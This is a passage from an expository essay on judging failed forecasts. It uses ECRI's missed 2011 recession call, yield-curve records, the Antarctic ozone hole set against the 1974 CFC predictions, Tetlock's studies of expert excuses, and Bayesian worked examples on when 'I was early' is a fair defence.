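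A recession followed the 2019 inversion, but the pandemic caused it. An ordinary recession might have come later in 2020, but the pandemic made it impossible to find out. BMO left the episode out of its count, which is the right choice for anyone testing the mechanism. By BMO's account, the three-month version has inverted ten times since 1966. Seven inversions preceded ordinary recessions, two were false alarms (1966 and 2022), and the tenth was 2019. With so few cases, the success rate changes noticeably depending on how 2019 is treated. It is 80% if 2019 is a hit, 70% if it is a miss and 78% if it is left out.

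### The chance of a recession without any forecast

Someone who predicts only that a recession is coming will almost certainly be right eventually, but the official recession dates show that such a prediction is of little use.

Between the end of the wartime recession in October 1945 and November 2026, 12 recessions began in about 81 years, or 0.148 a year. If they start at random at that average rate, the chance that at least one starts in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.148), or about 14%. (This is slightly less than 12 / 81 because random events sometimes bunch together in the same year.) If that hazard rate stays constant, the chance of at least one recession in *n* years is:

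1 − (1 − 0.14)ⁿ

| Period | Chance that at least one recession starts |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% |
| 1 year | 14% |
| 2 years | 26% |
| 5 years | 53% |
| 10 years | 78% |

Strictly, a new recession can begin only when the economy isn't already in one. Leaving out the months of recession raises the yearly hazard to about 16%, the five-year chance to 57% and the ten-year chance to 82%. The hazard probably isn't constant, since postwar expansions have lasted from 12 to 128 months, but 14% is good enough as a yardstick.

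If ECRI had said in September 2011 only that a recession was coming, it could have claimed success in February 2020, eight years and five months later. But anyone with the NBER's list of recessions could have put the chance of one within that time at 72%, without looking at any leading index. ECRI actually predicted a recession by the end of 2011, which had about a 4% chance by the same method, so a correct call would have been impressive in a way that an undated one never could be.

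Sumner suggested on Econlib (2024) that base rates explain much of the yield curve's reputation. Inversions tend to come late in an expansion, and the US has a recession roughly every five years, so one will often follow an inversion by chance. This is only part of the explanation. From 1980 until the 2022 inversion, a recession followed the two-year version five times out of six, always within 23 months. The constant hazard gives a 25% chance of a recession in that time. Even if being late in an expansion doubled the chance to 50%, five or more hits in six would happen by luck only about 11% of the time. Economists chose the indicator after seeing some of those recessions, so the record is weaker evidence than these odds imply. The curve probably still contained some information, but nowhere near enough to justify a forecast of 100%.

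Frequent false alarms are not always a fault, since most forecasters fail to predict recessions at all. The forecaster Herman Stekler thought his colleagues should predict recessions "early and often", and he claimed to have predicted nine of the last five. Mish (2015) recounted in *Herman Stekler Award for Bold, Inaccurate Recession Forecasting* that the economist Prakash Loungani proposed a Stekler Award for courage, with Achuthan as the winner for 2015. A bank that can prepare at low cost might accept four false alarms in nine, provided that each alarm has a date and the bank knows how often alarms occur.

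### Was a real danger averted?

ECRI admitted the false alarm in 2015 but stood by its mechanism. It held that the US economy had entered a "window of vulnerability" in the autumn of 2011, when almost any shock could cause a recession, but that no shock had arrived. In an explanation quoted at length in Validea's *How Fracking And The Fed Staved Off A Recession*, ECRI said that fast-rising American oil production had kept oil prices steady and that central banks' bond buying had kept stock markets calm. It concluded that the US had avoided a recession but had gone through the worst "non-recession" in over half a century.

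That could be true, but ECRI announced a recession in 2011 without any condition about shocks, and added the condition only afterwards. ECRI's theory also holds that a vulnerable economy almost always goes into recession because shocks arrive sooner or later, so a lack of shocks should rarely explain a missed recession.

ECRI's claim that there was no shock is also doubtful. In November 2011, the San Francisco Fed's *Future Recession Risks* warned that Europe's debt crisis had made the threat to the US economy worse, and ECRI itself reported a fresh recession in Italy and a deepening one in Spain. In a 2017 Bloomberg View column, Achuthan and his colleague Anirvan Banerji counted a Chinese boycott of Japanese exports as the shock behind Japan's 2012 recession. If a boycott qualifies, a debt crisis across much of Europe should too. Unless ECRI can define a shock without looking at whether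 a recession followed, no outcome could prove its defence wrong.

Advisor Perspectives defended ECRI's call by pointing to policy. On the day ECRI warned its clients, the Fed announced Operation Twist, a plan to lower long-term interest rates by swapping short-term bonds for long-term ones, and a third round of bond-buying followed in 2012. These measures may well have helped. But ECRI can't use this defence without giving up its claim that policymakers could do nothing. The blogger Mish, in *"Too Soon to Fret" Says ECRI, No Recession on Horizon*, pointed out that ECRI had taken the opposite view in 2008, when it called that year's downturn a "recession of choice" that quicker action could have prevented.

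Good evidence that a recession was averted would start with a measure of the risk that doesn't depend on ECRI. In 2011, forecasters on the Blue Chip panel, a regular survey, put the chance of a recession by the end of 2012 at 34.6%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Getting to the tipping point?* The risk was real, but an event with a one-in-three chance fails to happen two times in three, so the absence of a recession doesn't need to be explained by a rescue.

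Achuthan and Banerji offered Japan as a similar economy that had the danger without the protection. It had four slowdowns after the financial crisis, three of which turned into recessions after a shock. The US had three slowdowns, no comparable shocks by their account, and no recessions. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they acknowledge, Japan's economy was growing at only about 1% a year on average, half the American rate, so an ordinary slowdown could more easily push growth below zero.

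The timing of the Fed's rate cuts also rules out one defence of the 2022 inversion. Sumner argued that if a recession signal became reliable, the Fed would respond to it and prevent the recession, making the signal unreliable. That may be a good reason to expect every such signal to fail eventually. But the Fed first cut interest rates in September 2024, three months after the latest date in the table, so the cuts came too late to have prevented the predicted recession.

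BMO instead blamed changes in the bond market that had made the curve easier to invert. One was a fall in the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Fed officials' median estimate of it fell from 4.25% in 2012 to 2.875% in September 2024. This explanation is weak, because when the neutral rate is lower, any given interest rate slows the economy more. BMO's point about the Fed's bond purchases is better, because those purchases held down long-term yields and so let the curve invert with less pressure on borrowers than in the past. If that is what happened, the mechanism still works and only the threshold has moved, so a deeper inversion should still come before a recession. Testing this could take decades, because there have been only about ten inversions in sixty years.

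## Form: ozone loss over Antarctica

The ozone forecast is easier to study than a forecast of a recession that never came, because ozone did disappear, though in a way that no one had predicted. In 1974 two chemists warned that a family of industrial gases would slowly thin the ozone layer around the world. In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a loss caused by those same gases.

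Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, between roughly 10 and 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. More ultraviolet light at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

### The 1974 mechanism

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans because they aren't toxic and react with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happens to CFCs.

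CFCs barely dissolve in rain, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards until they are above much of the ozone that had shielded them from ultraviolet light. The light then splits a chlorine atom off the molecule. For CFC-11, one of the two most common types, the reaction is:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the ClO meets a single oxygen atom, the chlorine comes free again:

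Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two reactions together, the chlorine cancels out:

O₃ + O → 2O₂

Chlorine therefore acts as a catalyst, speeding up the reaction without being used up. An average chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before rain removes it from the air, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Rowland, 1991). Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the same cycle in 1973, but Rowland (1987) recalled that they had not yet published it when he and Molina found it independently. Molina and Rowland's main contribution was to identify CFCs as a large and growing source of chlorine.

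They also saw that the damage would last. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (1999), the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon roughly estimated how long it takes to remove CFC-11 from the atmosphere. Every five years or so, about a tenth of the air in the lower atmosphere passes through the upper stratosphere, where most of its CFC-11 breaks down. Removing most of the gas takes about ten such cycles, or about 50 years.

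Chemists expected a small, gradual loss of ozone all over the world, partly because most chlorine is held in two inactive compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which forms when ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide. In 1974 the chemist Paul Crutzen calculated that ClO would peak near 40 km, where the free oxygen atoms that the cycle also needs are plentiful, and that ozone loss would be greatest there too. But most ozone lies between 10 and 30 km, so even a large percentage loss at 40 km would hardly change the total.

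All these calculations covered only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland pointed this out in 1974, adding that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere. Leaving out the particles was the auxiliary assumption that turned out to matter most.

### Official estimates up to 1984

In 1975 Rowland and Molina estimated that CFCs had already removed about 1% of the world's ozone, and that the loss would eventually reach 15% or 20% if emissions continued indefinitely at the same rate. By then the US National Academy of Sciences had set up a panel on the problem, which published a report every two or three years. The 1982 report forecast a loss of 5% to 9% over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*).

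Even if the loss were spread evenly over the century, the first 1% would take between about 11 years (100 / 9) and 20 years (100 / 5). Ozone varies so much naturally that such a slow decline would be hard to detect. Solomon wrote that before 1985, scientists thought a loss of a few percent might become observable some time in the twenty-first century.

The calculations were less secure than they appear from these figures. Rowland described how a similar estimate changed for supersonic airliners, whose engines release nitrogen oxides that also destroy ozone. In 1975 modellers calculated that a fleet of 500 would cause substantial ozone loss. By about 1980, after chemists had revised some reaction rates, the models gave a slight increase in ozone for a large fleet of Concorde-type aircraft. A later re-evaluation returned the estimated loss to about its 1975 size.

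### The discovery at Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley, on the Antarctic coast, since 1957. Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units would make a layer 1 mm thick if all the ozone were brought down to sea-level pressure at 0°C. The October average at Halley was about 310 units in the decade from 1957 and less than 200 by 1984, a fall of at least:

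(310 − 200) / 310 = 35%

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the discovery in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They noted that recent assessments relied on models of a single latitude, 30° north, whose results people often accepted as global estimates by default. They also suggested CFCs as the likely cause. Shanklin recalled in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he had at first thought the decline might be unique to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest".

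Satellites soon confirmed that the loss covered roughly the whole continent. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) dated the start of the decline to about 1975. The table compares the forecast with what scientists found.

| | Forecast before 1985 | Observed over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% to 9% of the world's ozone over 100 years | About a third of the ozone over Halley in October by 1984 |
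| Onset | Observable some time in the 21st century | Under way from about 1975 |
| Place | Worldwide, with no special role for Antarctica | South of about 60°S |
| Height | Greatest near 40 km | About 12 to 25 km |
| Season | Similar all year | Spring, mostly September |

The first row exaggerates the mismatch, because it compares a global loss with a local one. Rowland reported that in 1987 the hole removed about 3% of the world's ozone within a month. That is what we would expect if an area covering a fifteenth of the planet lost 45% of its ozone:

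1/15 × 45% = 3%

A global loss of 3% was plausible by the standards of the 1982 report, although at a steady pace it would have taken 33 to 60 years. The forecasters' larger mistake was to expect the loss to be spread thinly over the whole world and the whole year. The actual loss was concentrated, which made it more harmful to anyone underneath. In December 1987, after the winds around Antarctica had weakened, ozone-poor air drifted over Melbourne, where ozone fell to the lowest December level yet recorded.

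The wrong forecast also affected which measurements scientists relied on. Rowland explained that they expected similar losses in every season, so they gave most weight to summer measurements, which vary least from year to year. Earlier analyses had missed that ozone in the northern temperate zone was falling mainly in winter.

### What the models left out

Even after the discovery, modellers could not reproduce the hole using reactions between gases alone. In their 1986 paper, Solomon and her co-authors proposed that the missing reactions took place on clouds.

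During the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex cuts off the air over the continent. With no sunlight to warm it, this air becomes extremely cold. At about −78°C, nitric acid and water freeze into tiny cloud particles, and ordinary ice clouds form a few degrees below that. On the surface of these particles, the two inactive chlorine compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

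This reaction is very slow in the gas phase but fast on ice. It releases chlorine gas (Cl₂), which even weak sunlight can split into chlorine atoms. The other product, nitric acid (HNO₃), stays in the cloud particles, some of which fall out of the stratosphere. This removes nitrogen that would otherwise turn ClO back into chlorine nitrate, so the chlorine stays active. *Polar Stratospheric Clouds and the Ozone Hole* (Hamill and Toon, 1991) recalls that modellers who added the cloud reactions still couldn't get enough ozone loss until someone found a way to remove the nitrogen.

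There was one more difficulty. In the 1974 cycle, ClO needs a free oxygen atom to release its chlorine, and the Antarctic spring sunlight is too weak to produce many. In 1987 Luisa Molina and Mario Molina found a cycle that works without them. Two ClO molecules join to form a pair, or dimer, which sunlight then breaks apart:

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

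Overall, two ozone molecules become three ordinary oxygen molecules:

2O₃ → 3O₂

According to Molina's *Role of chlorine in stratospheric chemistry* (1996), the ClO dimer falls apart at room temperature but survives in the polar cold. This cycle accounts for about 75% of the loss in the hole, and one involving bromine accounts for most of the rest. The dimer cycle also helps explain why the hole appeared so suddenly. Since two ClO molecules have to meet to form a dimer, doubling their concentration makes dimers form about four times as fast. A steady rise in chlorine could therefore destroy little ozone for years and then a great deal.

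Some evidence for this chemistry was available before 1985. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described a bright, iridescent Antarctic cloud in his diary in 1911, and in 1982 satellite data showed that such clouds were widespread there in winter. In 1978 John Noxon reported that nitrogen dioxide dropped sharply towards the poles, which no one could explain. Solomon thought scientists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood this "Noxon cliff" better.

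Rowland wrote that chemists had added surface reactions to their models in 1984 and found that future ozone losses could be much larger. But they had measured the reactions on laboratory surfaces rather than on ice. The conventional view was that only about one in 100,000 to one in a million collisions with a particle would lead to a reaction. When experimenters tested ice, they found that between one in ten and one in a hundred collisions did. A forecaster in 1984 could reasonably have doubted that the clouds mattered, but had good reason to give some probability to a much larger loss than the official estimates.

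### Two rival explanations and the 1987 flights

Explanations other than CFCs were also plausible. Some scientists thought that sunlight returning at the end of winter warmed the polar air and made it rise. Air from below, which contains much less ozone, would replace it, and the amount of ozone overhead would decrease without any chemical destruction. Others blamed the Sun, which had been very active in the early 1980s. Solar activity produces nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and if these sank into the stratosphere they could destroy ozone.

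The solar explanation required unusually high levels of nitrogen oxides over Antarctica, while the chlorine explanation required unusually low ones. Noxon's measurements had already shown low levels, and new measurements confirmed this. The ozone was also disappearing at lower altitudes than the solar theory implied. To test the air-motion theory, scientists tracked long-lived gases such as nitrous oxide and found that the Antarctic air was sinking in spring, not rising as the theory required.

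If the chlorine explanation was right, the vortex should have contained far more ClO than reactions between gases alone could produce. In 1987 scientists measured ClO from the ground at McMurdo Station in Antarctica, and others measured it from an ER-2, a high-altitude research aircraft, which they flew into the vortex from Punta Arenas in Chile. Gas reactions alone could have produced only about 0.01 parts per billion of ClO at around 20 km. Both groups found about 1 part per billion, a hundred times as much.

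The ER-2 measured ozone at the same time. Rowland described three of its flights, all at about 18 km:

| Date in 1987 | ClO inside the vortex | Ozone inside the vortex |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Rose sharply | Little changed |
| 16 September | High | Much lower |
| 21 September | High | Down 80% in a month |

On 16 September the aircraft crossed a ragged edge of the vortex, and ozone repeatedly fell where ClO rose. Air inside the vortex could have had more ClO and less ozone for separate reasons, but the August flight makes this much harder to argue. ClO was already high then, while the ozone was still there, and the ozone disappeared over the following weeks as the sunlight returned.

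The quantities also fitted. At the fastest, about 10¹¹ ozone molecules were disappearing from each cubic centimetre of air every day. With about 2 × 10⁹ ClO molecules in the same volume, each would have to account for:

10¹¹ / (2 × 10⁹) = 50 ozone molecules a day

That is about one every half hour for six weeks. Solomon calculated that at the measured levels of ClO and bromine, the known reactions would destroy nearly all the ozone near 20 km in 40 to 60 days, which broadly matches what happened.

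The ozone loss still depended on weather, because the clouds could form only in extreme cold. But temperature records showed little or no sign that Antarctic winters had become colder before the ozone loss began each September. The spring air did become colder afterwards, because there was less ozone to absorb sunlight and warm it.

### The loss near 40 km

The effect that chemists had originally predicted also appeared. Solomon reported that reactions between gases had destroyed about 10% of the ozone near 40 km by 1999. Researchers had seen signs of this loss for more than a decade but had only recently been able to measure it well. At northern mid-latitudes, the percentage loss was greatest near 40 km, where Crutzen had predicted.

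The pattern by latitude also matched. In 1984 Solomon and Rolando Garcia had predicted less ClO, and therefore less ozone loss, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, because rising air there carries extra methane, which turns chlorine into hydrogen chloride. Satellites later found both. This agreement in height and latitude is much better evidence for the original chemistry than a general decline in ozone, which could also have other causes.

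The gas-only calculation therefore worked in the upper stratosphere, well above the polar clouds. It worked less well lower down, even outside the polar regions. Molina wrote in 1996 that the observed loss at mid-latitudes still exceeded the modelled loss. Some of the same surface reactions can occur on volcanic particles and droplets of sulphuric acid, which are present far from the poles.

### Was the forecast right?

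The 1982 estimate cannot be fully tested, because it described what would happen over 100 years if CFC use kept growing, and governments stopped the growth. But the expectation that little would be visible before the twenty-first century was wrong by at least fifteen years. The forecasters were right about the direction of the change and the form of the smaller effect near 40 km, but wrong about the form of the largest effect. Their forecast would have been a poor guide to where to put instruments or whom to warn first.

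The predicted mechanism was much closer to correct. A good test is whether the hole would have formed without CFCs. Scott saw the clouds in 1911, and scientists at Halley found normal spring ozone levels in the late 1950s. The large change since then was in chlorine-containing gases, which rose in the lower atmosphere from 0.8 parts per billion in 1950 to about 4.0 in 1990, almost entirely because of industry. The Arctic has about as much chlorine as the Antarctic but is warmer and has fewer of these clouds, and its losses are smaller. A severe hole therefore needs both chlorine and extreme cold, and the Antarctic was already cold enough before chlorine rose.

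If the mechanism is the exact pair of reactions that Molina and Rowland published, they arguably had only half of it right for the ozone hole. The first reaction, in which chlorine attacks ozone, also operates in the hole, but the second, in which ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom, plays only a minor part there. The ozone loss near 40 km is better evidence for the full pair.

This objection is correct about the chemistry, but it applies the wrong standard to the warning. Molina and Rowland's central claim was that CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone catalytically. That claim would have failed over Antarctica if the chlorine had stayed in its inactive compounds or if rising air had caused the hole. The case for restricting CFCs rested on the same claim and did not depend on which reaction freed the chlorine.

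Chemists added the clouds only after seeing the hole, much as ECRI added its missing shock after seeing no recession. That might seem suspicious, but scientists could check the cloud explanation's consequences separately, in the laboratory and from aircraft, which is the main requirement for any repaired theory. The explanation could easily have failed those checks, for instance if the reactions had turned out to be slow on ice.

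The evidence confirms the mechanism but not the whole forecast. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Molina said that he and Rowland had made only "a very general prediction" and that the effect over Antarctica came as a surprise. He also said that research done before the hole was discovered allowed scientists to explain it within a few years. Having the mechanism right was useful because, without the work on CFCs, chemists in 1985 would have had far less basis for deciding whether chlorine, air motion or the Sun was the cause.

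### Acting before the details were known

Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper went almost unnoticed until a press conference at the American Chemical Society's meeting that September. In 1976 the United States announced controls on CFCs in aerosol sprays, and Canada, Norway and Sweden followed later in the decade. These rules did not cover refrigerators, plastic foam or the cleaning of electronics. In 1985 governments adopted an international convention to protect the ozone layer, but the first binding limits on CFC production came with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

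When governments reached agreement, the hole was widely known but its cause was still uncertain. Molina recalled that the expeditions were only beginning to collect the decisive data. On 24 September 1987, Rowland wrote that the precise chemistry was "still under intensive investigation". Douglass and her co-authors called the losses a "vivid backdrop" to the negotiations. The hole probably made agreement easier, but some governments had already acted on the mechanism alone when they introduced controls in the 1970s.

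The first version of the Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFC emissions by 1999, which was too little for gases that last so long. Molina and Rowland had calculated in 1974 that if emissions stayed level, CFCs would build up to 10 to 30 times their 1974 concentration. The final concentration is proportional to emissions, so half those emissions would still have led to 5 to 15 times the 1974 concentration. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC emissions by 2000, and industrialised countries stopped production at the end of 1995.

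The forecasters' error made the danger look smaller than it was. A government that assumed a poorly understood threat was probably exaggerated could have taken the 1982 estimate as a reason to wait for better science. The doubts about the chemistry justified a wider range of possible losses, including much larger ones, rather than a lower estimate, because an omitted process can make the outcome worse as easily as better.

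Waiting to cut emissions would have done lasting damage because the gases stay in the air for so long. In the simulations that Douglass and colleagues described, if CFC and related emissions grow by 3% a year, October ozone over Antarctica falls below 50 Dobson units by 2060, and the rest of the world also loses a large amount of ozone. With the emissions cuts, October ozone over Antarctica recovers to more than 300 units.

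## When a missed date counts against the mechanism

ECRI said first that its recession was late, then that it was hidden in the data, and finally that the economy had narrowly escaped it. Experts on world politics made similar excuses when the psychologist Philip Tetlock later asked them about their failed forecasts. But a forecaster who claims to have been early is sometimes right. To judge the claim, we need to compare how likely the wait was if the mechanism is real with how likely it was if it isn't.

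### How experts explain failed forecasts

In research published in 1998 and 1999, Tetlock collected specialists' predictions and questioned them again once the outcome was clear. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Specialists who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher said that it could easily have done so without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Tetlock called this the "I was almost right" defence.

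He also asked experts how easily the past could have gone differently. According to one popular theory, when a state becomes too powerful, others join forces against it, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. Tetlock asked whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking airfields and radar stations. Experts who believed the theory were more sceptical of such scenarios than their colleagues were. They rarely denied that the initial change could have happened, but most often replied that it would have made little difference to world history in the end.

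The experts who most wanted simple, settled answers were the most likely both to say "it almost happened" when this rescued a forecast and to reject the same kind of claim when it threatened a theory. Tetlock measured this preference with eight statements such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". He also asked the experts whether the twentieth century had to be so violent, and two raters scored how far each answer weighed opposing causes.

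Experts who relied heavily on these excuses also tended to keep their original confidence after their forecasts failed, while those who did not became less confident. The most confident forecasters made the most excuses, although a confident forecast that fails should change a person's mind the most.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on almost 20 years of such forecasts. Jason Collins's notes on the book describe a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. On average, the experts did barely better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. Steve LeCompte's review of the book lists seven defences the experts used when a forecast failed. The engineer from the bridge example could have used any of them when the cable was still whole after five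 years.

| Defence | What the engineer might say |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "The owner dried out the cable, so nobody has tested my forecast." |
| Outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen that the port would close and the lorries would stop." |
| Close call | "Half the wires had already gone." |
| Off on timing | "It will still snap, only later." |
| Unpredictable world | "Nobody can really predict when a cable will snap." |
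| The right mistake | "It was better to warn too early than too late." |
| Bad luck | "I gave it an 80% chance, and the other 20% happened." |

Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. According to LeCompte, when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made only 19% of the required change and foxes made 59%. When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

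The lopsidedness does more damage than the slowness. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory that gives some event an 80% chance, while a rival theory gives it 30%. The event doesn't happen, and then a second event with the same odds does. The table applies Tetlock's averages to this invented case.

| | Confidence at the start | After the miss | After the later hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 70% | 40% | 64% |
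| Fox | 70% | 52% | 66% |
| Hedgehog | 70% | 64% | 79% |

One miss and one hit should leave the expert slightly less confident. The fox ends up close to the correct level of confidence, because he adjusts too little after both the miss and the hit, and the two errors roughly cancel. The hedgehog ends up more confident, and this could keep happening throughout his career.

Tetlock warned against dismissing every excuse as "transparently defensive post hocery". Any of the seven excuses can be true. The hardliners did attempt a coup, and a theory that led someone to expect a hardline reaction deserves some credit. The excuses look less convincing taken together. Tetlock tried giving experts partial credit for the failures they described as near misses. LeCompte reports that this helped the hedgehogs, who had more failures to excuse, but that only implausibly generous credit closed the gap with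 the foxes. Experts were also unwilling to accept the same excuse from their rivals. Anyone tempted to say "I was only early" could first ask whether they would accept that from an opponent.

It also helps to have the original forecast in writing, since experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

### What a silent year is worth

A year in which the event does not happen is evidence against the mechanism only if the mechanism made the event more likely that year. To calculate how much our confidence in the mechanism should fall, we need to know how confident we were at the start, how likely the event is each year if the mechanism is real, and how likely it is each year if the mechanism is not.

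Suppose that we start at 50%. If the mechanism is real, the event has a 20% chance of happening each year. If not, it still has a 3% chance from other causes. A silent first year therefore had an 80% chance if the mechanism is real and a 97% chance if it is not, and our belief should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 45%

Now let *p* be the starting belief, *h* the hazard if the mechanism is real, and *g* the hazard if it is not. After *n* silent years:

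belief = p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + (1 − p)(1 − g)ⁿ]

After five years, 0.8⁵ is 0.328 and 0.97⁵ is 0.859. The two starting probabilities are both one half, so they cancel, and belief in the mechanism falls to 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.859), or 28%. After ten years it falls to 13%.

If the event then happens in year six, we multiply each side by that year's hazard:

(0.328 × 0.20) / (0.328 × 0.20 + 0.859 × 0.03) = 72%

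A more cautious forecaster might say that the same mechanism produces only a 5% hazard. The table compares the two.

| Silent years | Belief if the mechanism implies 20% a year | Belief if the event comes the next year | Belief if the mechanism implies 5% a year | Belief if the event comes the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 87% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% | 47% | 60% |
| 10 | 13% | 49% | 45% | 58% |
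| 20 | 2% | 12% | 40% | 52% |

Ten years without the event reduce belief in the cautious forecaster's mechanism by only five points, because a 5% hazard is hard to distinguish from 3%. For the same reason, an event in year six raises belief by only about 13 points, compared with 44 for the bolder forecaster. A vague date therefore limits both how much belief in a mechanism falls when the event doesn't happen and how much it rises when it does. The cautious forecaster also can't sound urgent, since a 5% hazard gives the event only a 40% chance of happening within ten years, compared with 89% under the bolder forecast.

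In the bottom row, if the mechanism implies a 20% hazard and the event comes in year 21, belief rises only to 12%. A mechanism that strong would very rarely take so long (0.8²⁰ is about 1%), so the event probably had some other cause. In this example, an event in year 11 or later leaves us less confident in the mechanism than we were at the start. A forecaster who said a collapse was close therefore deserves little credit if one comes decades later.

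### When "I was early" is a good defence

The table uses a constant hazard, but for many mechanisms the hazard changes over time. A cable that has just begun to rust is unlikely to snap for years. If the annual hazard were 3% for the first five years with or without rust, and rust then raised it to 20%, five years without a break would leave our belief that the cable is rusting at 50%. Another five would lower it to 28%. Some chemists expected visible ozone loss only in the twenty-first century, so it didn't count against their mechanism when instruments showed little in 1980.

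The absence of the predicted event is also rarely the only evidence. House prices kept rising for three years after Baker's 2002 warning. With the hazards in the first half of the table, that would have reduced belief in his bubble from 50% to 36%. But the gap between prices and rents widened over the same three years. If that was three times as likely with a bubble as without one, belief should have risen to 63% instead. The factor of three is invented, and economists who thought that low interest rates justified high prices would have chosen a number closer to one. Still, an off-on-timing defence can be reasonable if the forecaster has other evidence of this kind for the mechanism.

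A forecaster may also have been unsure of the rate at the start. Suppose we split our 50% belief in the mechanism evenly between a fast version with a 20% hazard and a slow one with a 5% hazard. After ten years without the event, our belief in the mechanism is 32%, compared with 13% if we had considered only the fast version. About 85% of that remaining belief is in the slow version. The off-on-timing defence is therefore partly correct, because we have learned more about the mechanism's speed than about whether it exists.

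But a forecaster who accepts this defence can't go on saying that the event is about to happen, because even if the mechanism is real, the chance of the event in the next year is now about 7%, not 20%. And the 32% probability that the mechanism is real applies only to someone who took the slow version seriously at the start. A forecaster who considered only the 20% rate, waited ten years and then switched to 5% would raise that probability from 13% to 45% with no new evidence for the mechanism.

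### Which premise to blame

A forecaster who switches from a fast hazard to a slow one keeps the mechanism and changes an auxiliary assumption. This is logically consistent, because a missed date does not show which premise was false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

Duhem did not think people may blame whichever premise they like least. The philosopher Larry Laudan opens *Demystifying Underdetermination* with Duhem's remark that some opinions are unreasonable even though they contain no contradiction. Laudan argues that people who draw sweeping conclusions from the problem confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable to believe.

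Probabilities make the difference clear. Suppose that a forecaster is 90% sure of a mechanism and 60% sure of the rate needed to get a date from it. The two are independent, and the date is right only if both are true. Before the date passes, there are four possibilities:

| | Rate correct | Rate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism real | 54% | 36% |
| Mechanism not real | 6% | 4% |

A missed date rules out the 54% chance that the mechanism and the rate are both right. In the remaining 46%, the mechanism is real in 36 / 46 = 78% of cases, and the rate is correct in 6 / 46 = 13%. The miss counts mostly against the rate because the forecaster was less sure of it to begin with (60%, compared with 90% for the mechanism). If those starting beliefs were swapped, the results would be too, and belief in the mechanism would fall to 13%.

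A missed date therefore counts heavily against a mechanism when the forecast's other premises were more certain than the mechanism. One cable outlasting its forecast would not make anyone doubt that rust weakens steel, because the engineer's estimate of the rate was far less certain. ECRI was in a weaker position because the doubtful part of its call was whether its indexes had detected a recession at all.

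This calculation depends on honest starting probabilities, which are hard to recover afterwards. Once the date has passed, a forecaster can easily come to believe they doubted the rate all along. Writing down their confidence in each premise at the start would prevent that, but few forecasters do it.

### When a mechanism is worth defending

Scientists often keep a theory after a prediction fails, and they are often right to. In *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos separated a theory's "hard core", the claims its supporters will not give up, from a "protective belt" of assumptions they are willing to change. In a dated forecast, the mechanism belongs to the core, while the rate, the threshold and the starting condition belong to the belt.

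Lakatos's distinction describes how people save good theories, but people can save bad ones in the same way. Paul Meehl, in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, held that a theory is worth defending only if it already has "money in the bank", which it gets by predicting things that would be very surprising if the theory were false. In his example, if a theory of the weather predicts rain at some point next April, nobody will be impressed when it rains. If it correctly picks out the five days on which rain will fall, people will take notice, and if it also gives the amount for each day, they will take it very seriously.

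Meehl thought that a near miss could earn credit too, provided that the prediction was precise. He proposed a rough index, which Ladislas Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*:

credit = (1 − error / plausible range) × (1 − width of the prediction / plausible range)

Suppose that before anyone inspected the bridge, a break at any time in the next 50 years seemed plausible. The engineer's five-year forecast missed by seven years, so the credit is:

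(1 − 7/50) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.77

Someone who predicted a break within 40 years would have been right, but would score only 1 × (1 − 40/50) = 0.20. The index gives a higher score to a precise forecast that misses than to a vague one that comes true, which is often the right judgement about how much the forecaster knew.

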